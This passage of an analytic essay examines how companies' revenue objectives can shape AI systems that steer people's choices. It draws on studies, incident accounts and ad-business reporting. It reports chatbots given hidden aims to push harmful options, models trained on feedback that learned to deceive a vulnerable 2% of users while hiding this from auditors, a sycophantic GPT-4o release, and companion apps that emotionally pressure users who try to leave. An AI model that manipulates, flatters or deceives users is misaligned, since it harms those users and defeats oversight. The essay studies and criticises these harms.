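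Participants had more reason to care in a trust game in the same paper. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, whose objective was to earn as much as possible, returned a lot at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human investors than the fair version described below did, and more than a comparison condition with random play. This adversary used people's desire to make money to take money from them.

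The researchers then used the same method to enforce a fairer outcome, changing the objective to making both sides' total earnings equal. In this version, which 155 people played, if someone invested 10 units, the system had 30 to divide, and returning about a third left each side with 20. It also built trust early, but it used that trust to raise investments to a level where it could share the proceeds evenly. The gap between the two sides' earnings was significantly smaller than with the profit-seeking version.

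Even a schedule that ignores the individual can have some effect. In a third task, people had to press the space bar for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary chose the order of 350 symbols but received no information about how anyone responded. It put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people were more likely to slip. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under a random order. The difference is small, but the task gave the adversary very few ways to influence people.

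### Whether steering leaves a detectable trace

If reward schedules can steer people covertly, an outside auditor would want to detect the steering from people's behaviour. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) claim to have a method for doing so. They fit a recurrent network with only four internal units to people's choices, then calculate its fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which the network would settle if the same event, such as choosing the first option and getting nothing, kept happening.

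Under an adversary, the fixed point for that unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing the option again, they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%. Going unrewarded would then no longer have put people off, which makes sense for players whose target was rewarded only occasionally. The proposed audit fits such a network to each user's records and raises an alarm if the fixed point drifts outside the normal range. George and colleagues also claim to predict who is susceptible before any steering begins, with a correlation of −0.60 between a person's starting point and their susceptibility, which would account for 36% of the variation in susceptibility between people.

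The status of this work is unclear. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists it twice on its website, with the same title and the same four names but different abstracts. According to one abstract, adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape" of people's decisions. In the other, George and colleagues say that adversaries change specific components, and that in the two-option task only the responses to unrewarded choices shifted significantly. Neither listing gives the dataset, the review the work received, or whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop. The work is probably a reanalysis of data that Dezfouli and colleagues published, since its tasks match two of theirs.

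If so, the prediction needs to be read with particular care. The 157 people in the two-square experiment played only against the adversary, so there would be no earlier record of their normal play from which to predict their susceptibility. The starting points might come from simulated players instead. The relationship also has a reported slope of −0.86. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved, a slope near −1 would appear whenever everyone ended up in roughly the same place, because those who started lowest would have moved the most.

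Even a reliable detector of drift would not identify the cause. For example, a shopper may stop being put off by one empty shelf because they have learned that the shop usually has what they want. To find the cause, an auditor would need to obtain the records and compare users under different objectives, and the provider controls both.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

A chatbot can change a person's choice without controlling any rewards, by changing what the person believes about the options. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a randomised trial with 233 participants. Each person considered three hypothetical situations, which were either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional, such as dealing with a conflict. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included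 products that didn't exist, and the harmful emotional responses included blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three chatbots and then rated the options again. The neutral chatbot tried to benefit the user. The second had instructions to covertly push a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

In the financial situations, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. Sabour and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the neutral chatbot, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, so the plainer manipulative chatbot raised the rate by between 27 and 33 percentage points. In the emotional situations, the rate was about 42% with both manipulative chatbots and 12.8% with the neutral one. People in the financial situations also switched to the good option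 less often, in only about 5% of cases with the manipulative chatbots compared with 31.7% with the neutral one.

The added tactics made no measurable difference to how often people moved to a harmful option, and they may have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people who used the chatbot with added tactics volunteered that they had noticed signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the one without them. Still, between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

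The chatbots mostly changed people's views of how to get what they already wanted. A person looking for a sensible purchase still wanted one afterwards, but now had a higher opinion of a bad product. Sabour and colleagues report shifts in preferences, and the ratings did shift, but the underlying want could have stayed the same, so I'd be cautious about calling that a changed drive.

 The result fits exploiting a drive better.

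The stakes were also imaginary, and people may defend their own money more carefully than a fictional budget. The second ratings followed the conversation, so they don't show whether the effect would last after a night's sleep or a talk with a friend. The researchers also told the chatbots to manipulate, so the trial shows what a chatbot with a hidden objective can do, but not that training for revenue would produce such an objective.

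### Wanting and liking over four weeks

The closest test of preference shift comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to turn its relationship-seeking up or down. This trait included humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience.

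The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the AI was. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the cold ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people were tiring of the warm versions and growing to like the cold ones. Users did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

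Attachment, by contrast, rose over the month in every group, and it rose faster with warmer models. The main measure was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended, which was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. Meanwhile, people felt less understood as the weeks went by. On average, then, wanting separated from liking in the direction that Robinson and Berridge describe for addiction, though in a far milder form.

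The size of that separation needs careful interpretation, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and some sadness at an ending is normal. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end. Kirk and colleagues classed 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell, but that figure includes people who talked to cold versions. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or roughly 4 in 100. When people also discussed personal matters, there was one extra case for every 11.

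The best evidence of a changed drive is that people who had used warm versions reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future than users of cold versions did. The difference was about 6 points after the researchers adjusted for people's answers at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. These results together suggest that repeated use changed the want itself, although people may not act on their stated intentions. The comparison also doesn't show whether warm versions raised the want or cold ones lowered it.

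A behavioural check gave a less clear result. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They were twice as likely to do so after a month as after one conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-conversation studies. Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions of the AI than to cold ones.

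The warm versions did not clearly satisfy the drive either. They improved people's mood after a conversation, but by less as the month went on. They made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing, though four weeks may be too short for such benefits or harms to appear. The measurements stopped at the end of the month, so nobody knows whether the new intention lasted.

Those averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that promote wellbeing, recounts a widely reported case in which a late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story. The chatbot kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency, while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated over several days. One case can't show how often this happens, or what would have happened to that user otherwise.

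Kirk's trial also shows how a myopic objective could change people by accident. Participants found the moderately warm setting most appealing and also became most attached under it, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that setting. Developers often train chatbots on users' approval of single replies or conversations, which is when warmth is most attractive. A chatbot trained on these first impressions would become warmer because users like warmth immediately, and users would become attached even though attachment was never part of the objective. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls this reliance on immediate preferences at the expense of longer-term effects "alignment myopia".

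### Whose wants the system should serve

Having the system serve what the person wanted at the start is not always safe, as Carroll and colleagues show. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's wishes on the first day might go on encouraging an unhealthy way of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that, across a whole population, systems that hold closely to people's past preferences will fit them less and less well as society changes. Serving the person's original wants also doesn't guarantee that those wants will survive. In another of Carroll's examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him miserable. A system that served the ambition would lead him into a life he hated and keep him there.

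Serving the person's final wants is worse in one respect, because it lets the system change the person into someone who approves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows a strategy only if every version of the person that could result would like it at least as much as having no system. For Bob, only doing nothing passes this test. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

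More recent work tries to regulate how systems change people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wants in commercially useful directions and then appears only to serve them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on such shifts. It measures the distance between how a person's preferences would develop under the system and how they would develop under some baseline, then caps both the shift in any single step and the total over a period. If the caps were 0.1 a week and 1 a year, an app that shifted someone's preferences by 0.05 every week would stay under the weekly cap but reach the yearly one after 20 weeks.

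The main concern in *Constructive Alignment* is shifts that leave people worse off, but measuring how far a person's wants have moved isn't enough to identify those shifts. An app that gave a man a love of opera could use up the same allowance as one that gave him a love of slot machines.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the owner used its current product as the baseline, any influence that product already had would count as zero. Comparing the product with no system would avoid this, but would also count changes that people had sought, such as a new interest in a subject they asked to study. A more useful baseline for judging control would be the same system trained without the owner's commercial objective. Usually only the owner can build that version, so an outside regulator would need access to the training process or the power to order the comparison.

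## How a company's income becomes the system's training signal

A company's commercial objective rarely appears in training as money. Payments come too seldom, and depend on too many other things, to show which of a chatbot's replies were good. Companies therefore use quicker measurements. For example, a firm that relies on monthly subscriptions might set a target of keeping more customers past the first month. To avoid waiting that long for results, the product team looks for a metric that predicts the target and changes within days, such as the length of conversations. Engineers can then use that metric to change the chatbot's behavior, either through an A/B test, which compares versions of the system on random groups of users, or by training a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how well a reply will score.

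Each step replaces one quantity with a stand-in for it, and what users would endorse on reflection can get lost along the way.

### An early example from Chai

Chai Research, the company behind a popular companion app, published an unusually open account of this process in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to build chatbots that people would come back to. They used records of how people behaved in conversations to label replies automatically, then trained a reward model on the labels. For each user message, the chatbot produced sample replies, and the system rejected those the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%.

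Chai's later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), concedes that retention may not match what a company really cares about. Its alternative is the average time that each visiting user spends, which it calculates from

$$E_n(t) = \frac{1}{|G_n|}\sum_{u \in G_n} E^{(u)}(t)$$

Here *G* is a group of users who all have the same version of the chatbot. The term inside the sum is 1 if a user interacts with the chatbot around time *t*, and 0 otherwise. If 120 people in a group of 1,000 are chatting, engagement is 0.12. If 150 out of 1,000 are chatting with another version, its engagement is 0.15, and the ratio of 1.25 counts in its favour. A user whom the chatbot is comforting adds as much to the score as one who has been trying to get to bed for half an hour.

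The rise in retention is still some evidence that people liked the selected replies, since nobody made them return. But it isn't conclusive, because in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to the chatbot while enjoying the warmer versions less.

### What different kinds of income reward

A provider's income affects which metrics it has reason to care about. The table sets out the main incentives.

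| Source of income | What brings in money | User behaviour it rewards | Where the user may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Views, clicks or purchases | Frequent visits and conversations close to a purchase | Spending more time or money than they wanted |
| Flat subscription | Renewal | Enough use to renew, and little more | Rationed help, or a product that is hard to leave |
| Payment per use | Each message or task | Heavy use | Long answers and unnecessary steps |
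| Enterprise contracts | Renewal by an employer | Whatever use the employer values | The employer's aims outweigh the worker's |
| Sales commission | Completed sales | Buying more, or buying dearer things | Advice that favours the better-paying product |
| Device sales | Buying the device | Buying and upgrading | Early replacement and weak support for old devices |

Of the ways a company can earn revenue, a flat subscription gives it the least reason to seek as much of people's attention as it can get. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and each message costs the provider two cents. Someone who sends 200 messages leaves the provider $16, while someone who sends 1,500 costs it $10 more than they pay. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence* reports a more extreme case, in which some users of coding tools ran up bills of more than $35,000 in a month on a $200 plan. That figure comes from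 an investor's research page, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a typical cost. Still, once a customer is sure to renew, further use only adds to the provider's expenses.

So not every provider aims for engagement. A subscription creates a different conflict of interest, because the provider gains from anything that makes customers reluctant to leave, whether that is good work or a store of memories they can't take elsewhere. This may be the more serious problem for a merged AI layer, because the provider wouldn't need to occupy much of a person's day if the person felt unable to cancel.

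Without ads, each message from someone on a chatbot's free plan costs the company money. Advertising can reverse the company's incentive, because a message then makes money if the expected ad income is higher than the cost of answering. OpenAI's terms reflect this trade-off. Users of ChatGPT's free plan can switch ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

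Many providers combine several kinds of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and metered access for developers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that advertising revenue was running at an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026, compared with total revenue of $20 billion in 2025. With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar per user a year, whereas a Plus subscriber pays $240. The average understates what OpenAI earns from people who actually see ads, because it includes subscribers on ad-free plans and users in countries without ads. Even so, OpenAI currently has a strong financial reason not to annoy paying customers for the sake of advertisers.

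### Training a chatbot on approval

A company can also train a chatbot on users' approval, for example by letting them click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each reply. This can teach the chatbot to manipulate users, even though approval looks like a safer signal than time spent because people are at least giving an opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings.

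When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. That makes the manipulation hard to detect. An auditor who looked at conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user at all. Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad replies during training, helped in some settings and backfired in others. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often real people would reward this behaviour.

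Five months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

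OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

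A small example shows how this can happen. Say an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w*, the totals are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8 + 0.5w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.9w$$

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above 0.5. An engineer could have a good reason to raise *w* above that, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

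OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar information. The company gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on such a test. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

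This is good evidence that a change in the owner's objective can change how a system treats very many people within days, but much weaker evidence about the role of money. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue. The company's first explanation, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A non-profit that trained on the same clicks could have made the same mistake.

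### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The link to income is closer in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. Longer use brings these apps more advertising income and more chances to sell extras. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

Users often say goodbye before they leave a chatbot, which gives the app a last chance to change their minds. In the records that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, depending on the chatbot. The share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

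To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user in six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at a photo they could show. Others pleaded for company or described grabbing the user by the arm.

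| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The 37.4% figure is the average for the first five apps. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it was the only one with no paid extras. De Freitas and colleagues take its zero rate as support for their view that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because it rests on one app and Flourish differs from the others in more than its income. Chai also complicates the comparison, because it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps even though its company had published methods for lengthening conversations.

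The audit doesn't show why the companions behaved this way either. A company might have trained them to hold on to users, or used A/B tests to select versions that did. But language models also learn from fiction and human conversation, where people who are fond of each other do say "already?" when one of them leaves, and on some of these apps users write the characters themselves. A company might also have noticed the behaviour and left it alone because usage looked healthy.

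An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether the tactics work. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

After the polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective tactic was for Jessie to mention that she wanted to say one more thing, after which people sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. That is nearly 16 times as many messages, slightly more than the paper's claim of "up to 14×". The other four tactics produced between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

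Curiosity explained the difference for the "one more thing" message, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages under every tactic, as people stayed just long enough to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite to the chatbot, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

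These people were telling the product that they wanted to stop using it, so it would be a mistake to count their messages as a sign of satisfaction. The tactic exploits what we earlier called a drive, such as curiosity or the wish to be polite. The harm in the experiment was tiny, because even the most effective tactic took only about 80 seconds of people's time. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have had no strong wish to go. The cumulative effect over years would matter more, with a companion that can predict which unfinished story a particular person can't resist.

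### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, began showing ads in 2026. That January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that ads wouldn't influence answers and that advertisers wouldn't see conversations. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Tests began in the United States in February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* confirms that the more expensive plans still had no ads.

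OpenAI has described how it chooses an ad. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for products that might suit the user. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* retells an example in which someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new range. The orchestrator might search for shoes suitable for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two subjects. If personalisation is on, the orchestrator can also draw on past conversations, leaving out sensitive information. The system then filters and scores the ads it finds and enters the best ones in an auction, though often it shows no ad.

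The auction considers relevance as well as price, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's total. If a hiking shop bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, its total is 2.4. A luggage company that bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 gets 2.0. The shop wins and pays $2.50, because 2.5 × 0.8 is 2.0. This gives users some protection, since an advertiser with little to offer them has to pay much more to win. The amount of protection depends on whether "relevant" means useful to the user or merely likely to get a click.

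AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that the orchestrator runs separately from the system that writes answers, and Osmundson's (2026) *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* covers the same design. If the description is accurate, no advertiser can pay to change a sentence in a reply. But the description comes from OpenAI, and separate software doesn't rule out a slower kind of influence. Suppose the company tests two versions of the answering model, and one happens to end more replies by offering to compare products. That version would lead to more ads and clicks. If ad income counted at all in the choice between the two, advertising would shape the answers even though the answering model had never seen an ad.

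There is no public evidence that OpenAI chooses models this way, and its principles put trust and user experience ahead of revenue. An outsider would have trouble checking. Comparing answers from a free account and an ad-free one wouldn't help if the same model serves both, because the answers would match whether or not ad income had influenced the choice of model. This is why the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* calls for independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that train the model's behaviour.

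OpenAI's promise about time is plausible because advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Three hours of conversation about a divorce may bring in nothing, while two minutes about running shoes might earn several dollars. The risk in this business is therefore that a chatbot will steer conversations toward shopping, which would not show up in a measure of screen time.

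The newest ad format goes further in that direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of sponsored agents, chatbots that speak for a business after a user clicks its ad. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that OpenAI builds and runs the agents from the business's instructions. OpenAI's head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, described shoppers comparing size, colour and price before exploring related purchases. Users can see from the label that the agent represents the business, whereas participants in Sabour's manipulation trial didn't know whose side their agent was on. But the promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers doesn't cover these conversations, because they are ads themselves.

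OpenAI has also already changed how ads look in ChatGPT and which ads it allows. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that ads went from a shaded box with "sponsored" prominently at the top to no box and a less obvious label at the side. OpenAI maintains that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four changes to the advertising rules between March and August.

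In October 2025, Meta announced that from that December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they saw on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. A conversation can then raise ad income without containing an ad, so keeping ads out of the assistant's answers wouldn't remove the incentive to get people talking about things that advertisers care about.

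Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, promised in February 2026 to keep it free of ads. That removes one conflict of interest, but subscriptions and payment per use still create others.

### Whether users can discipline providers

Many economists would object that a company can't work against its customers for long. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another within a minute, and a reputation for manipulation would hurt a business that depends on people confiding in it. Shomair made this case for OpenAI in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He ranks user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last, and he mentions turning down requests from advertising partners.

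Some of the evidence supports the objection. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model within days. In their final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others. Anthropic used the issue to promote itself in commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl, in which a trainer and a therapist interrupt their advice to sell things. AdExchanger cites estimates that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users rose 11% after the game.

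Those figures show that people will try an alternative, though any product might gain from a Super Bowl commercial, and downloading a rival doesn't mean leaving ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept growing, to more than 1.2 billion weekly users by October. OpenAI said in March that ads had no impact on its measures of trust. Users may have reasonably decided that the ads were harmless, but the growth is equally consistent with users disliking the ads, though not enough to leave.

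Market discipline works best against tactics that users can notice. In the farewell experiments, users penalized coercive and needy messages most heavily. The "one more thing" message kept people longest, yet only 4.1% of those who replied to it reacted negatively. A company that tested all five tactics and dropped the ones users resented would probably keep the most effective one. The sycophantic GPT-4o was caught because its flattery was excessive. A model that flattered people a little less might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

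The company may also fail to notice that it is losing users. Suppose a companion app loses 5% of its users each month, so the average user stays 20 months. A new farewell message raises monthly income per user by 10% but drives some users away. The company breaks even if the monthly loss rises to 5.5%, because the average stay falls to 18.2 months and 1.1 × 18.2 is about 20. A one-month test with 10,000 users in each group, the group size that Chai reported, would miss a rise from 5% to 5.5% about two times in three. The extra income could show up clearly within days. So even a company that cared only about long-term profit might keep a feature that was driving customers away.

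Leaving also helps only if there is something better to move to. Talkie's rate of manipulative farewells was 57%, and a user who switched to PolyBuzz would have found a rate of 59%. Attachment makes switching even harder. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which users reported reactions resembling grief after Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app. People don't shop around for a companion they would grieve for as they would for a search engine. As the calculation for the cursor game showed, the more a person loses by leaving, the further a system can steer them before they go.

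Reputation is a particularly poor safeguard for a vulnerable minority. If a system behaves well with 98% of its users, as the models in Williams and Carroll's experiments did, most reviews will be honest and favourable. If the system had a billion users, the remaining 2% would still be 20 million people.

Advertisers can protect themselves better than users can. They get reports on clicks, costs and sales, and they can stop paying when the results disappoint. AdExchanger cites an estimate that ChatGPT had about 60,000 active advertisers in early October, compared with the 100,000 that had tried it, although some of the difference may be seasonal. Users can see which ads ChatGPT showed them, but they get no report on whether they bought more than they otherwise would have, or on how a change in the model affected them. Competition therefore puts more pressure on OpenAI to satisfy advertisers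 about their results than users about effects they can't see.

Market discipline is still useful. It probably explains why the major chatbots don't beg people to stay, and it gives a subscription business good reasons to be helpful. But it depends on the source of income staying the same. Storyboard18 reports that Altman called advertising a "last resort" before OpenAI adopted it in January 2026. The change was understandable, since free users are expensive and most people won't pay. Similarly, a person could merge with an AI layer under a flat subscription and find some years later that the provider needs a new source of income, when cancelling would be much harder.

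## What a brain interface adds to the owner's influence

The companies described so far reach people through screens and speakers. A brain interface could let its owner read a person's intentions before they act, stimulate their brain without showing them anything, and make it much harder for them to leave.

Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials. Brain stimulators are far more common. Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease* reports that more than 40,000 people already had one model, Medtronic's Percept, when US regulators approved in 2025 a new mode that lets it respond to brain activity.

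### Reading an intention before the person acts

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, and its threads carry 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. When a paralysed user tries to move a hand, software turns the resulting brain activity into cursor movements.

Neuralink measures performance in bits per second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) reports the company's figure for an able-bodied person using a mouse, which is 8 to 10 on average. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32, although ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, notes that nobody has independently checked the company's claim to have beaten most able-bodied people. Even if the figure is right, an able-bodied person who switched from a mouse to an implant and matched the record would gain about one to three bits per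 second. When Musk argues for merging, he imagines a machine that communicates at terabits per second.

Speech implants work similarly. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's website, describes a system from 2023 that records 192 channels of brain activity in 50-millisecond slices. A neural network converts each slice into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and a language model uses these to assemble a likely sentence. The system produced 62 words a minute and got 23.8% of them wrong. One participant in Neuralink's trials has since reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors, according to company figures in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026).

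Both kinds of implant detect an attempt to do something. The essay compares a motor-cortex decoder to a repaired wire between intention and action, and argues that the decoder doesn't read private thoughts because other parts of the brain handle those. This is a good reason not to describe today's implants as mind-reading.

Newer features are starting to act on intentions earlier. Neuralink has demonstrated a "teleporting" cursor that jumps straight to the target the user has in mind. Its speech software used to need a button press to start and stop, but Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that a prototype now detects when the user is trying to speak. This greatly helps people who can't press a button, but it also means the software determines when they have started talking to it.

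Reading wants or attention would require signals from more of the brain. The MIT essay cites a study in which researchers used an MRI scanner to reconstruct the gist of language that people heard or imagined. Participants could disrupt the decoding by thinking about something else, so it worked only with their cooperation. MRI scanners aren't portable, and the portable alternatives are at an earlier stage. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a blog post by the startup Aleph, presents a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain, taken through the skull. Blood flow follows the activity of neurons, so this kind of imaging could eventually support decoding, but the image itself doesn't show what someone is thinking. Aleph also estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain.

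If a company could read attention directly, it would learn things that it can only infer from taps and pauses on a phone. This could matter because the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained steered simulated choices much better when it had learned from a realistic model of people. A brain signal might improve such a model. But the steering machine in the cursor game had no model of the person, so a company doesn't need to read anyone's brain to steer them.

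### When the decoder has to guess

Reading can also influence the person being read. Brain signals are noisy, so a decoder has to combine them with an estimate of what the person probably means. In the language of probability,

$$P(\text{intention}\mid\text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal}\mid\text{intention}) \times P(\text{intention})$$

The last term, called the prior, is the probability the system assigns to each possibility before it processes the signal. Whoever builds the system can change it.

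Suppose a man with an implant wants a coffee, and the signal fits the café on the corner better than a large chain, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the system starts with equal priors for both, it chooses the café with 60% confidence. But suppose the chain pays a commission and the owner sets the prior at 0.3 for the café and 0.7 for the chain. The café then scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the chain scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the system orders from the chain with 61% confidence. The man did want coffee, so he may well assume that he chose the chain himself.

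Better hardware would reduce this kind of influence by providing a clearer signal, which is a point in favour of Musk's demand for bandwidth. If the signal fits the café by 0.95 to 0.05, the café still gets a probability of 89% despite the biased prior. The bias matters most when the person hasn't quite made up their mind, because then even a perfect recording of their brain would be ambiguous.

The same thing can happen without a commission. A prior based on the choices of millions of customers would favour popular ones, so a person with unusual tastes would have to signal them more clearly than other people signal theirs.

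Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery, relies heavily on this kind of context. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, compares a decoded thought to a weak GPS signal, which becomes useful once you add a map and a route. She imagines a morning in 2027 when a headband picks up her vague reactions to some graphs, and Conduit's model turns them into written instructions for a coding assistant. The instructions go out automatically every ten seconds, while she is still reading or making coffee.

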